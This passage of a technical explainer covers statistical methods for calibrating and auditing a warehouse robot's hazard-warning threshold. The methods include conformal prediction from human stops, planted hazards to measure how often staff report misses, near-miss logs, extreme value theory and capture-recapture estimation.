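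Conformal prediction sets how close a state must be to a known error state to trigger a warning. The method measures the distance from each of the N error states to its nearest neighbour among the others, and uses the k-th smallest of these distances as the limit, with k calculated as for the hazard threshold. With 25 error states and a permitted miss rate of 20%, k is 21. If future errors come from the same source, the system will fail to warn in at most 20% of the runs that a person would have stopped, on average over possible sets of error states.

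The method doesn't need a separate calibration set, so with 25 stops the permitted miss rate can be set as low as 1 in 26, or 3.8%. The guarantee holds for any measure of distance, but a poor one causes more false alarms. Feldman and colleagues reduced these by subtracting the distance to the nearest safe state from the distance to the nearest error state.

The method was first tested in simulation on a drone whose controller had no information about the obstacles in a room. The simulator stopped a run when the drone collided with something, which happened in 52% of runs. When the warning system used 25 crashes as data and had a permitted miss rate of 20%, none of 50 test runs ended in a collision. In another test, a warning made the drone switch to a backup controller that steered towards an earlier safe flight, and 14% of runs ended in a collision. When the original controller was instead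 kept in use but forbidden to enter the flagged region, the rate was still 32%, because the drone flew differently and hit the corners of obstacles.

In the tests with human labels, the only observer was one of the researchers, who stopped 45 of 200 simulated flights towards a gate. Feldman and colleagues repeatedly built the warning system from 30 of the stopped flights and tested it on the other 15. The average miss rate stayed within the permitted level.

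To prepare for the tests on a real drone, the observer stopped 52 of 100 simulated flights around a table, a ladder and a gate. The researchers allowed a miss rate of 9.6%, so that about 5% of all flights would become unsafe without a warning. The drone then made 30 real flights, five for each of six start and goal pairs. It flew higher over the table and no longer went through the ladder, but 30 flights are too few to confirm the 5% rate.

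The guarantee assumes that the observer stops every unsafe run when it first becomes unsafe. Any run that the observer lets continue counts as safe, so the system is guaranteed only to agree with the observer, who may be wrong. In a warehouse with five misses a day, of which people notice one, the system would learn from that one and offer no guarantee for the other four. With the score that uses safe states, the unnoticed misses would also count as safe examples and make similar scenes less likely to trigger a warning.

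The guarantee still holds if an observer stops the robot early, and the system then warns at the point where the observer becomes uneasy. An operator can get the same effect by marking a state a few steps before the stop. With two observers, Feldman and colleagues suggest building a flagged region from each person's stops and checking how well it covers the other person's stops. If the observers disagree, the robot can warn when it enters either region.

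The stops must also include every kind of failure. The simulated drone's permitted miss rate was 5%. Its actual miss rate stayed near 5% as long as the data included crashes on both sides of the room, even when the test flights had a different mix. When the data covered only one side, the miss rate rose sharply as more test flights started on the other side.

### Deciding whether to act, ask or learn

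*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) uses questions for unclear instructions and human takeovers for tasks the robot can't do. The system generates ten possible movements for a robot arm, and a learned simulator predicts the result of each. One vision-language model describes these results in words, and another estimates how likely each description is to match the user's instruction. "None of the above" is always an option.

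Conformal prediction then produces a set of plausible options, which determines what the robot does:

- If the set contains a single movement, the robot carries it out.
- If it contains several options, the robot asks the user a question, such as which bin to use.
- If it contains only "none of the above", the robot asks the user to take over and later learns from the correction.

The researchers calibrated the system on 80 pairs of starting scenes and instructions, half of them ambiguous, with a coverage target of 85%. Each task involved two or three decisions, so they used the worst score in each task to make the guarantee hold for every decision.

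In one test, a real robot arm put a cup into one of two bins. An earlier system without calibration succeeded in 80% of trials with clear instructions and 50% with ambiguous ones. Adding calibration and letting the robot ask questions raised these rates to 85% and 65%, and retraining on corrections raised them further to 90% and 80%. Each rate comes from only 20 trials, so a 15-point gain is a difference of three trials. The system also needed less human help than two other methods. The table shows the average share of time steps that needed human help, counting each question as one step.

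| Task | Yuan and colleagues' system | Person intervenes at will (HG-DAgger) | Robot asks when copies of its policy disagree (EnsembleDAgger) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup into a bin | 6% | 10% | 16% |
| Block into a hole | 5% | 6% | 26% |
| Nut onto a peg (simulated) | 5.8% | 20% | 27% |

The guarantee doesn't require anyone to watch the robot. It assumes that people marked the right options in the calibration cases and that future instructions resemble those cases. When the robot asks a question, success also depends on the user answering correctly. The simulator's predictions and the VLM's descriptions must also be accurate, which Yuan and colleagues list as a limitation.

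### Questions that never reveal a miss

A robot that asks for help only when it is unsure gets no feedback on its confident errors. After the simulated expert changed preferences, EnsembleDAgger's error rate reached 100%, but its intervention rate rose only slightly, probably because all copies of its policy had learned the location the expert used to prefer.

The same thing would happen in the warehouse if the robot asked for help whenever its prediction set contained both "in use" and "stored". The robot follows the stricter label, so the constraint is already active whenever it asks. The answer can show that the constraint was correct or spurious, but not that the robot missed one. If "in use" scores 0.90, above the threshold of 0.80, the set contains only "stored" and the robot drives on without asking.

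If the robot got feedback only from these questions, the online update could only lower the threshold. Each confirmed catch would lower it by 0.0025, so 120 would take it from 0.80 to 0.50. Below 0.50, the set can't contain both labels because their scores add up to one, so the robot would stop asking. To find cases where it is confident but wrong, the robot also has to ask at random moments, as in a random audit.

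### Overrides and the pressure to lower the threshold

Spurious constraints delay people's work and misses usually don't, so overrides are likely to outnumber reports of misses.

Suppose staff override 60 spurious constraints a day and report one of the five daily misses. The correct update ignores these overrides. But a programmer might lower the threshold by 0.0025 for each override and raise it by 0.0475 for each reported miss. The threshold would then fall by about 0.10 on the first day. If overrides continued at the same rate, it would stop falling only when staff reported 3.2 misses a day, or about 16 actual misses at the same reporting rate. Overrides would become less frequent as the threshold fell, so the final miss rate would be somewhat lower. Managers who lower the threshold by hand to stop complaints introduce the same bias.

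An override doesn't prove that there was no hazard. Factory workers have disabled guards and other protective devices on machines for decades. HVBG (2006), an association of German accident insurers, studied the problem partly by collecting assessments from about a thousand safety experts. According to DGUV, the German Social Accident Insurance, the study found that workers bypassed over a third of safeguards on metalworking machines.

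DGUV's research institute completed a newer survey of about 840 safety specialists in 2022. EUROGIP's *Germany* (2022) reports the specialists' estimates that protective devices are tampered with on more than a quarter of all machines and that this causes about 10,000 injuries a year, some of them fatal. DGUV's *Prevent the defeating of safeguards* adds that supervisors tolerated tampering more often than expected, and that tampering was more frequent where they tolerated it. *Stop defeating* links the problem to safeguards that don't fit the work and that people come to see as a nuisance.

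These figures are specialists' estimates, and they concern machine guards rather than a robot's constraints. Even so, they give the operator good reason to check the recording before counting an override as evidence of a spurious constraint. If a technician really was on the ladder, the robot was right to apply the constraint and somebody overrode it.

### Why fewer complaints may not mean fewer misses

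People watch a system less closely when it seldom fails. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites an experiment in which people detected more failures when the automation was less reliable. Even then, they detected fewer failures than people who did the task manually. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* cites several studies in which people couldn't maintain effective attention for hours at a time.

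A failure makes people more alert, but the effect can wear off quickly. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people supervising AI coding agents noticed hidden defects more often immediately after a visible failure, but this advantage shrank if the agent did something correctly in between. In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (2026), participants watched videos of a robot picking up and placing objects, then bet on either the robot's success or a coin toss, and could lose $2 of their pay. After any type of failure, they saw the robot as reliable again once it succeeded.

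If staff report a smaller share of misses as the robot improves, reports fall faster than misses. Suppose the robot encounters 3,000 hazards a month. In the first month it misses 10% of them, and staff report 40% of the misses, which gives 120 reports. After a software update, the miss rate falls to 5%, but staff report only 20% of the misses, which gives 30 reports. Misses have halved, but reports have fallen by three quarters. An operator who still assumes that staff report 40% of misses would estimate a miss rate of 2.5% instead of 5%.

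Reporting also varies from person to person. *Understanding Is Key* observed rail signallers working with an automated system and found that those who understood and trusted it more tended to intervene less. If the day shift reacts to 40% of misses and the night shift to 5%, a simple average gives 22.5%, so ten reports suggest about 44 misses. But if 80% of misses happen at night, the overall reporting probability is 12%, and ten reports represent about 83 misses. The operator should therefore estimate the reporting probability separately for each shift.

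Checking whether people appear attentive doesn't solve the problem. *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* notes that drivers have fooled steering-wheel sensors by placing objects on the wheel. A better test is to create a known miss and see whether anyone reacts.

### Measuring the reporting probability with planted hazards

Many airports use a similar test because real weapons seldom appear in baggage. They insert recorded X-ray images of threats into the images of passengers' bags. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) explains that this keeps screeners alert and identifies those who detect too few threats.

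The warehouse operator can stage misses with a mannequin on a ladder. The robot ignores the constraint for that ladder and passes too close, while collision avoidance stays on and people keep away from the ladder. The test could go like this:

1. Decide in advance which reactions count, such as a stop or a report before the end of the shift.
2. Choose places and times that match where natural misses occur, as far as audits have revealed them.
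3. Tell staff that tests will take place, but not when or where.
4. Stage two misses a day for 20 days and count the reactions.
5. Leave these cases out of the online update, because the robot missed them deliberately.

If staff react to 8 of the 40 staged misses, the estimated reporting probability is 20%, with a 95% interval of about 9% to 36%. Ten reports of natural misses in a month then imply

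10 / 0.20 = 50 misses,

with a range of 28 to 111. The robot encounters about 3,000 hazards a month, so even 111 misses would put the miss rate at 3.7%, below the 5% target.

But this range doesn't account for chance variation in the number of reports. Allowing for both uncertainties, there could be about 200 misses, more than the 150 a month that the target permits. A larger test would reduce part of this uncertainty. With 32 reactions to 160 staged misses, the interval for the reporting probability would be about 14% to 27%, and ten reports would imply 37 to 71 misses, before allowing for chance variation in the number of reports. If staff reacted to none of 40 staged misses, the reporting probability could be anywhere from zero to about 9%, and the reports would give no upper limit on the number of misses.

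All these estimates assume that people notice planted and natural misses equally often. A mannequin can't shout when the robot comes too close, so the test may underestimate how often people react to natural misses and so overestimate the number of misses. Staging misses in busy aisles has the opposite effect. Staging too many also has this effect, because each one that somebody notices reminds staff to watch the robot.

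Planted misses that look unrealistic could also affect the result. Some inserted X-ray images look artificial, so Riz à Porta and colleagues had screeners rate a sample of them for visual flaws. The warehouse operator could show staff from another site recordings of planted and natural misses, with the mannequin and the technician blurred, and ask which were planted. If they can tell, something about the staging other than the mannequin or technician is unrealistic.

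Random audits allow a more direct test because they find natural misses whether or not anyone reacted. The split plan audits 18 hazards a day at the loading bays and aisle crossings, so at a 5% miss rate it takes about 22 days to collect 20 natural misses. The operator can then compare how often staff reacted to these with how often they reacted to the planted misses in the same zones.

With samples this small, the comparison will detect only large differences. Suppose all 40 planted misses were in those zones, and staff reacted to 8 of them but to only 1 of the 20 natural misses. Even if people noticed both kinds equally often, there would be about a one-in-eight chance that one or none of the nine reactions were to natural misses. An operator who trusts the 20% reaction rate only to within a factor of two should take ten reports to mean between 25 and 100 misses, even before allowing for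 chance.

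## Near-miss logs and what they leave out

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but didn't, though some definitions are broader than others. Georgetown McDonough, a business school, quotes an aviation definition that includes any occurrence, other than an accident, that "affected or could have affected the safety of operation". *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) counts only good outcomes that depended on chance, which excludes disasters that somebody averted at the last minute. A warehouse should log those too, because something has gone wrong if a technician has to jump clear of the robot.

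A near miss does not always mean that the robot overlooked a hazard, because it also depends on how the robot moved afterward. A robot may recognise a technician on a ladder and still nearly hit him because its brakes are worn. It may also overlook him but happen to pass three metres away, in which case there is no near miss.

### What the robot can log

| Log entry | What triggers it | What it leaves out |
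|---|---|---|
| Protective stop | The scanner detects something inside a fixed zone around the robot and cuts the drive | Close passes just outside the zone |
| Minimum separation | The smallest distance to a person or object during a pass falls below a cut-off | Hazards that don't depend on distance |
| Time to collision | The gap divided by the closing speed falls below a cut-off | Close passes on a parallel course |
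| Late filter activation | A constraint becomes active when the robot can no longer keep the required distance | Hazards that the VLM never recognises |
| Worker report | Somebody presses a button or fills in a form | Events that nobody noticed or wanted to report |

Several of these measures are worth logging because each catches different events. When the robot drives past the ladder 0.3 metres away, it isn't on a collision course, so only the minimum separation shows a problem. If it drives straight at the ladder and the constraint becomes active 1.2 metres away, it needs 0.75 metres to stop and ends up 0.45 metres from the technician. The log then contains a late activation, which is a miss because the constraint was inactive at the 1.75-metre braking point.

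### From a log entry to a label

A log entry is a reason to look at the recording. A reviewer can turn it into a label like this:

1. Merge all entries from the same encounter. A protective stop, a short distance and a worker's report may all describe one pass.
2. Identify the real hazard, if there was one, and check whether its constraint was active at the braking point, as with human corrections. If it wasn't, record a miss.
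3. If the constraint was active, compare the filter's command with the robot's motion. An unsafe command points to the filter or the robot's estimate of its position. If the command was safe but the robot didn't follow it, the fault is probably in the brakes or motors.
4. If the constraint was inactive, simulate the motion again from the braking point with the constraint switched on. If the robot still comes too close, it has a planning or braking fault as well.

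*Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis* (2020) describes a similar test for cars. The test reruns a simulation with a modified planner, starting only the vehicle's minimum reaction time before the failure, because starting much earlier could change the whole encounter. If no modification prevents the failure, the case is of little use for improving the planner.

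Only near misses caused by wrong hazard judgements should affect the threshold. Raising it because of a worn brake would add spurious constraints without shortening the robot's stopping distance. Hazards the robot never detected can't help set the threshold either. An undetected ladder, for example, has no nonconformity score, so no threshold would have activated its constraint.

### Why most misses never enter the log

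A miss creates an automatic entry only if the robot then comes close to something or recognises the hazard late. How often it comes close depends on the floor plan as well as on the VLM. Suppose four of the five daily misses happen at the loading bays and aisle crossings, where the robot has plenty of room and one miss in twenty leads to a near miss. The fifth happens in a narrow aisle, where three in five misses lead to one. On average, the log gains 0.2 near misses a day from the bays and crossings and 0.6 from the aisles, so three quarters of the entries come from the places with a fifth of the misses. Over 30 days, 150 misses produce about 24 entries, and widening the aisles would reduce that number without improving the VLM's judgements.

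The safety filter can also stop the robot before anyone can tell whether it would have missed a hazard, which statisticians call censoring. Suppose the robot stops for something else at 20 of the 100 daily hazards, such as a pallet or a constraint around another object, before its judgement of the hazard matters. It misses four of the other 80. Dividing by all 100 gives a miss rate of 4%, but wrongly counts every interrupted pass as a success. Dividing by 80 gives 5%, which is right if the interrupted passes resemble the others. They may differ, because the clutter that stopped the robot may also have hidden people. If the robot would have missed three of those 20 hazards, the rate without interruptions would be 7%.

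In a near-miss log, a robot with many spurious constraints looks better at recognising hazards than it is, because it stops so often that few of its misses can develop into near misses. Some of those misses will appear only when the operator lowers the threshold.

A near-miss log also leaves out conflicts that people prevent by moving out of the robot's way. MyJoyOnline's *'We had to get out of the way'* reports that a Chicago resident had to dodge a delivery robot while walking with his family, and that he said people often step into the street to avoid the machines. A log based on distance would record a comfortable gap, even though the pedestrian created it.

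### The cut-off decides the count

*Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (2025) sorts simulated encounters by their lowest time to collision. An encounter is classed as a near-crash at up to 0.5 seconds, high risk at up to 1.0, and a minor conflict at up to 2.0.

The widest category would include correct behaviour by the warehouse robot. If the robot drives straight towards an occupied ladder at 1.5 metres per second and brakes at the right point, its time to collision is 1.17 seconds. Every such stop would enter the log as a minor conflict. With a cut-off of 0.5 seconds, a robot moving at full speed would be logged only if it came within 0.75 metres of the ladder, where it could barely stop in time.

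No cut-off is right for every purpose, so the operator should store the lowest value from each encounter rather than only a count. They can then recalculate the count if another site uses a different definition. Monthly counts are also comparable only if the sensors stay the same, because a scanner that detects people earlier will produce more protective stops even if nothing else changes.

### Hazards with no small distance

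Carrying an open container of liquid over electronics can be dangerous even if the robot moves perfectly and nobody is in the building. The relevant distance is between the container and the electronics, and even that may be large, since liquid falls. *ANNIE* (2025), which classifies ways robots can break safety rules, includes handing somebody a cup of hot tea. In that case the robot is supposed to come close to the person, and the danger is scalding.

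Such a hazard can cause serious harm. In December 2018, an automated machine at an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey punctured a can of bear repellent and released concentrated capsaicin, the main ingredient of pepper spray, according to the investigation quoted in *Whose Risks Count?* (2026). Twenty-four workers went to hospital, one of them in critical condition. The machine's job was presumably to handle goods, so its closeness to the can would not have looked unusual, even though the can's contents were dangerous.

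Some research data also defines near misses by distance. *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) uses the distance between a robot and a person to determine the near-miss periods in its simulated benchmark. That suits a test of whether VLMs can anticipate contact, but a good result wouldn't show that a VLM can recognise a leaking carton above a charging station.

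The operator can add rules for particular combinations, such as logging every time an open liquid passes above electronics. The robot then has to recognise both objects, and if it relies on the VLM for this, the log will miss events involving objects the VLM fails to recognise. Barcodes and stock records are a better source where they exist, because they can identify a can of repellent even when the camera image shows only a cardboard box.

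### Reports that cost the reporter something

Workers can report hazards of any kind, but reporting takes time and may bring blame. Employees on temporary contracts may also fear losing their jobs. *Under-reporting of non-fatal occupational injuries among precarious and non-precarious workers in Sweden* estimates that 22.6% of injuries went unreported among workers in precarious employment, compared with 15% among those in standard employment. The study doesn't establish how much of the difference comes from fear. Near misses probably go unreported more often than injuries because they hurt nobody.

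Workers also report what feels dangerous, which may have little to do with the constraint. In a simulated loading task, *Perceived Safety During Human-Robot Interaction with an Autonomous Mobile Robot* (2026) found that the robot's speed and path had the largest effects of the factors it tested. Warehouse staff may therefore report a fast robot that keeps its distance but not a slow one that passes too close to a ladder.

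A button that saves the last minute of video without recording who pressed it would remove much of the effort and risk of blame involved in reporting a near miss. Setting a target for fewer near-miss reports would undo this benefit, because the easiest way to meet the target is to stop reporting.

Public data on deployed robots and vehicles does not fill the gap, because the available figures mostly count collisions. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) counts 648 crashes that the robotaxi company Waymo reported in four US cities between June 2025 and April 2026, over an estimated 116 million miles. That is 5.6 crashes per million miles, a rate that does not include close calls. The paper gives a range of 100 to 130 million miles for the distance, which would put the rate between 5.0 and 6.5.

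There is less data for sidewalk robots. Two delivery robots shattered bus shelters in Chicago within a week in March 2026. Coco, which operated one of them, called its collision the company's first with such a structure in over a million miles, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Food delivery robots shatter 2 Chicago bus shelters*. One event in a million miles is compatible with a true rate between one in 40 million miles and one in 180,000.

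### Extrapolating from close calls to collisions

One confirmed near miss proves that the robot can overlook a certain kind of hazard, and the operator can stage similar cases for the calibration set. Estimating how often the robot will hit somebody requires a statistical model, because counting encounters below a cut-off doesn't by itself give the probability of a crash (*From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control*, 2026).

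Traffic researchers use extreme value theory, a branch of statistics developed for rare events such as floods. They reverse the sign of the time to collision, so that larger values are more dangerous and zero is a crash, and fit a curve to the most dangerous encounters. The block maxima approach uses the worst encounter from each period, such as a shift. The peaks over threshold approach uses every encounter beyond a cut-off. *Safety analysis of passing maneuvers using extreme value theory* compares the two approaches for head-on collisions during overtaking, and *Freeway safety estimation using extreme value theory approaches* compares them for 4,189 lane changes on freeways.

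*Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* (2026) uses a generalized Pareto distribution, the standard curve for peaks over threshold, and scales the result from the observation period to a year. If c is the cut-off in seconds, the chance that a near miss is a collision is

(1 + shape × c/scale)^(−1/shape).

The scale describes how far the encounters typically go beyond the cut-off, and the shape describes how quickly the most extreme ones become rare. As the shape approaches zero, the formula becomes e^(−c/scale).

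Suppose the warehouse logs 300 near misses a year with a cut-off of one second, and the fitted scale is 0.2 seconds. With a shape of zero, 0.67% of the near misses would be collisions, or about two a year. A shape of −0.1 would give 0.3 a year, and a shape of 0.1 would give 5.2. A sample of 300 near misses can't determine the shape much more precisely than that. Errors in the fitted scale partly offset errors in the shape, but the 95% interval still runs from about 0.7 to 5.6 collisions a year, assuming the curve is correct and the encounters are independent.

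*Real-time risk estimation for active road safety* (2024) checked such a model using data from Waymo's sensors at six sites. The researchers fitted the model to part of the data, then used it to predict the number of near misses at cut-offs from 0.9 down to 0.2 seconds. It predicted too few of the milder ones and too many of the severe ones. The error at the severe end is a concern because the extrapolation to a collision starts there. The check used near misses rather than crashes, so it doesn't show how wrong the crash estimates were.

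The method is attractive because it can give an answer before anyone gets hurt. In a simulation of right-angle collisions at intersections, *Using Imaging Technology to Evaluate Highway Safety* found that a few weeks of close encounters could give estimates about as precise as three years of crash counts. Estimates from shorter periods varied widely.

A robot's protective stop creates a further problem because it interrupts most approaches at the edge of the scanner's zone, leaving few encounters between that edge and a collision. The remaining dangerous cases may be those in which the scanner failed, and a curve fitted to successful stops provides little information about them. The curve would also estimate only a collision rate, which can stay low while the robot misses many hazards.

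### Replaying what did not happen

Simulation can help estimate what would have happened in encounters that ended early. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) describes how Waymo simulated the few seconds after a safety driver took control to find out whether the automated system would have caused a collision or near miss. Waymo acknowledged that its models of human behaviour still needed work.

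In the warehouse, a counterfactual replay starts from the recorded positions and speeds. The operator removes whatever stopped the robot, lets the simulated robot continue and checks whether the constraint becomes active in time. The crash-derived scenarios mentioned earlier follow the same steps, with the other vehicle on a predetermined path. If the robot had continued, the technician might have moved away or climbed down in front of it, so keeping him on his recorded path, though just as simple, may not show what would have happened.

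The robot's motion is easier to simulate than the VLM's output. If a pallet stopped the robot four metres from the ladder, the robot never took a camera image from the braking point at 1.75 metres. The operator would have to generate one, and the VLM might give a clean, generated technician a lower nonconformity score than a real one behind a dusty rack. The replay would then show the robot catching a hazard it would have missed in the warehouse. If the robot passed the same ladder at other times that afternoon, real images from those passes are a better substitute.

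Replay is more reliable for testing how a different threshold would have changed a completely recorded encounter. The stored scores show when the constraint would have become active, so only the motion after that has to be simulated.

### The dispute over accident ratios

Herbert Heinrich, a pioneer of industrial safety, proposed in the 1930s that near misses, minor injuries and major injuries occur in a fixed ratio of 300 to 29 to 1. If this held for robots, an operator could estimate the number of major injuries by dividing the near-miss count by 300, without further statistical analysis.

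Heinrich's critics have good reasons. *Reviewing Heinrich* (Manuele, 2011) challenges two myths in safety practice. *Examining the foundation*, in Safety+Health, reports Manuele's earlier objection that Heinrich changed the ratio in later editions without explaining why. Heinrich also attributed 88% of accidents to people's unsafe acts, a view that makes reporting a near miss feel like admitting fault.

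*Examining Factors That Influence the Existence of Heinrich’s Safety Triangle* (2018) uses data from more than 25,000 establishments and separates two ideas that people often combine: that the ratio of minor to severe events has a triangular shape, and that minor and severe events have similar causes. In ISHN's *The safety triangle*, the study's lead author, Patrick Yorio, explains that less severe events at a mine helped predict a later fatal event there. This gives the triangle some support, but the claim that less severe events can warn of a fatal one is much weaker than the claim that the two occur in a fixed ratio.

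A fixed ratio of near misses to injuries can't be right for the warehouse robot, because changing the cut-off from one second to two might double the number of near misses without any more injuries. Causes also matter, since fewer close passes near ladders would suggest a lower risk of accidents involving ladders, but not of accidents involving cans of bear repellent.

### When a close call looks like a success

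A near miss can make people less careful. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions led to a success, a near miss or a failure. Participants gave the manager similar ratings after a near miss and after a success, but significantly different ratings after a failure.

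In further experiments, some participants received near-miss information before choosing between a safer and a riskier option. In one version, both groups received the same failure data, but the control group's text omitted the paragraph about near misses. People who had the extra information chose the riskier option more often. Dillon and Tinsley considered whether this was a reasonable response to new evidence, but concluded that people felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure.

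Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011) argue in *Why Near‐Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* that people can similarly mistake luck in earlier storms for resilience. But near misses don't always have this effect. The researchers' article on PreventionWeb distinguishes "resilient" near misses, which people take as proof that the system can cope, from "vulnerable" ones, which draw attention to how easily it could have failed.

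The wording of a log entry can affect whether a manager sees a success or a danger. "Delivery completed, no contact" sounds like a success, but "Passed 30 centimetres from an occupied ladder without slowing down" describes the same event and makes the danger clear. A run of lucky outcomes is also weaker evidence than it feels. If each such pass had a 1 in 20 chance of causing an injury, there would still be a 36% chance of completing 20 of them without one. Even a thousand harmless passes wouldn't mean the robot had judged them correctly.

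### Estimating how many misses went unrecorded

If two channels record near misses separately, the overlap between their records can indicate how many near misses are in neither. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the size of animal populations. They mark some animals, release them and count how many in the next catch have marks.

Suppose the warehouse introduces an easy reporting button. Over ten days, the robot encounters 1,000 hazards and workers report 30 confirmed misses. A reviewer who can't see these reports replays recordings and finds 20 misses, 12 of which the workers also reported. The workers therefore reported 12 of the reviewer's 20, or 60%. If they reported 60% of all misses, the total is

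30 × 20 / 12 = 50.

Workers alone reported 18 misses, the reviewer alone found eight, and both found another 12, for a total of 38. *Capture-recapture analysis of all-cause mortality data in Bohol, Philippines* gives a formula for estimating the cases missing from both sources, which here is 18 × 8 / 12 = 12. That brings the estimated total to 50 misses, with a standard error of six or seven. Among 1,000 hazards, 50 misses would put the miss rate exactly on the 5% target.

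The Swedish injury study applied this method to two registers of 70,063 and 44,075 injuries, with 31,189 appearing in both. The simple formula gives an estimate of about 16,060 injuries missing from both. Adjusting for sex, age and country of birth lowered the estimate to 13,522.

The calculation assumes that a miss reported by workers is no more likely than any other to turn up in the replay. This assumption fails if worker reports and the replay both find the obvious cases. With the numbers below, the log is the same as before, but there are twice as many misses.

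| Kind of miss | True number | Workers report | Replay finds | Expected in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 20 | 90%, or 18 | 60%, or 12 | 10.8 |
| Hard to notice | 80 | 15%, or 12 | 10%, or 8 | 1.2 |
| Total | 100 | 30 | 20 | 12 |

Within each row, the two channels are independent. When the rows are combined, the channels overlap far more than independent channels would, because nearly all the shared cases are obvious ones. The formula therefore estimates 50 misses when there are actually 100. Workers report 30% of the misses, not the 60% implied by that estimate, and the true miss rate is 10%, twice the target.

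Calculating each row separately would give the right answer, but the operator would need to reliably tell obvious misses from hard-to-notice ones. The expected overlap for hard-to-notice misses is also only 1.2, so there is a roughly 30% chance that none appears in both channels and the formula has no finite answer.

The estimate becomes too high instead if the reviewer skips encounters that workers have already reported, because this shrinks the overlap. Poor matching has the same effect. If two of the 12 shared cases have the wrong time on the report and the operator counts them as separate events, the estimate rises from 50 to 60.

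Choosing recordings at random and hiding the reports from the reviewer prevent some of these problems, but the reviewer can still miss a technician whom the camera barely shows. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* cites the warning that nobody can test the method's assumptions directly. *The Czech Surveillance System for Invasive Pneumococcal Disease, 2008-2013* partially checked them by looking for a correlation between the two sources across subgroups. In the warehouse, if both channels find a larger share of misses on the day shift than on the night shift, the combined estimate is probably too low. The operator can also estimate the 60% by planting hazards.

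*Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends at least three sources, because measuring the dependence between two requires a third. Stop-button presses and written reports from the same workers wouldn't be separate enough to count as two sources. The study in Bohol merged two closely connected official registers before comparing them with church records, and the operator should merge the presses and written reports in the same way. Footage from a ceiling camera would make a better third source.

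## Labels made by machines, and adjustment without labels

A person would need about 28 hours to label one day's 10,000 judgements, but a machine could keep up by labelling one about every nine seconds. The labels could come from a larger model, a later view of the same scene, a second sensor or the robot's control system. A few methods adjust the threshold without labels. All of these sources and methods can be wrong, and the harm depends largely on whether they are wrong about the same hazards as the robot.

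### A larger model as the labeller

CoSMO, the home-robot system that keeps the largest clearance any plausible label requires, runs a small VLM on the robot. Wang and colleagues get labels for its online update from what they call an expert, which can be a larger model on a remote server or a person. The system works like this:

1. The robot divides the floor into 10-centimetre cells. For each cell, the small VLM turns the matching part of the image into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar images and phrases close together.
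2. The nonconformity score of a label is the distance between the cell's embedding and the embedding of the label's text.
3. After a delay, the expert returns the correct label and clearance for every cell within 60 centimetres of where the robot was. The system adds any new label to its list.
4. The system computes the score of the correct label in each of those cells and keeps only the highest.
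5. If the highest score is above the current threshold, the update counts an error. It then adjusts the error level as in Adaptive Conformal Inference and reads the new threshold off the past scores.

Adding labels to the list changes their probabilities, which have to add up to one, but doesn't change scores based on distance. In one test, when the list grew from one label to four, coverage fell from 100% to 0% for a method that used probabilities and a fixed threshold, while CoSMO's coverage stayed at about 90%.

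Keeping only the highest score makes the standard stricter. A single badly judged cell counts as an error for the whole neighbourhood, so 90% coverage means that at 90% of steps, every cell near the robot has its correct label in the prediction set. The warehouse robot would need a larger neighbourhood, because it has to start braking 1.75 metres from a ladder.

### What the delay does to the guarantee

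The update compares an old score with the current threshold. The telescoping argument still works, so the recorded error rate approaches alpha equally fast whatever the delay. But the record describes the place where the robot was, while its safety depends on where it is now. Wang and colleagues therefore bound the long-run share of steps at which the robot is too close to something by

alpha + tau × Delta + 2 × epsilon.

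Here tau is the delay in steps, and Delta is the most that the distribution of scores can change from one step to the next. Epsilon is the most that knowing the earlier errors can change the probability of an error now. With alpha = 10%, a delay of 10 steps, Delta = 0.2 percentage points and epsilon = 2 percentage points, the bound is 10 + 2 + 4 = 16%.

Delta and epsilon can both be large. Delta must cover the most abrupt step, such as driving through the door of a cold store. If that step shifts the distribution by 10 points, a delay of nine steps raises the bound to 100%. Epsilon can be large because the same objects stay within reach for many steps. If errors normally occur on 10% of steps but one error makes the next almost certain, epsilon is close to 90 points.

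The method did better in practice. Wang and colleagues tried delays of 0 to 100 steps on 330 simulated episodes. The threshold settled at about the same value each time, although coverage fluctuated more with longer delays. The robot had a semantic collision, meaning it entered a hazard's clearance zone, in 10.0% to 10.9% of episodes (33 to 36). With so few collisions, the test could have detected only a large effect.

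### Simulated homes and a real robot

The main experiment used 2,195 simulated episodes with a coverage target of 90%. A semantic collision ended the episode.

| Version | Semantic collisions | Episodes with all goals reached |
|---|---|---|
| Geometry only | 25.5% | 11.3% |
| Most likely label, no calibration | 13.1% | 18.4% |
| CoSMO with the simulator's true labels | 9.8% | 13.8% |
| CoSMO with labels from a detector | 10.5% | 16.5% |

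Most of the reduction in the collision rate came from using the most likely label and a different obstacle detector, which together lowered it by 12.4 percentage points. Calibration lowered it by another 3.3. Replacing the true labels with labels from Grounding-DINO, a model that finds objects from text descriptions, led to about 15 more collisions, a difference that could be due to chance.

Machine labels did less well in a smaller test of 330 episodes with an 80% coverage target. The collision rate was 8.2% with true labels and 13.0% with the detector's labels. Wang and colleagues write that the detector version still did better than uncalibrated labels, but in their table the uncalibrated version has a slightly lower rate of 12.4%, a difference of two episodes. They suggest that the small sample exaggerated the disadvantage of using the detector.

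They also ran 30 trials with a four-legged robot that looked for a chair while avoiding objects such as teddy bears and comic books. Grounding-DINO supplied the labels, with a delay of 0.13 to 0.45 seconds. The robot reached its goal in 14 trials and had a semantic collision in five (16.67%). With so few trials, the 95% interval for the collision rate is about 6% to 35%.

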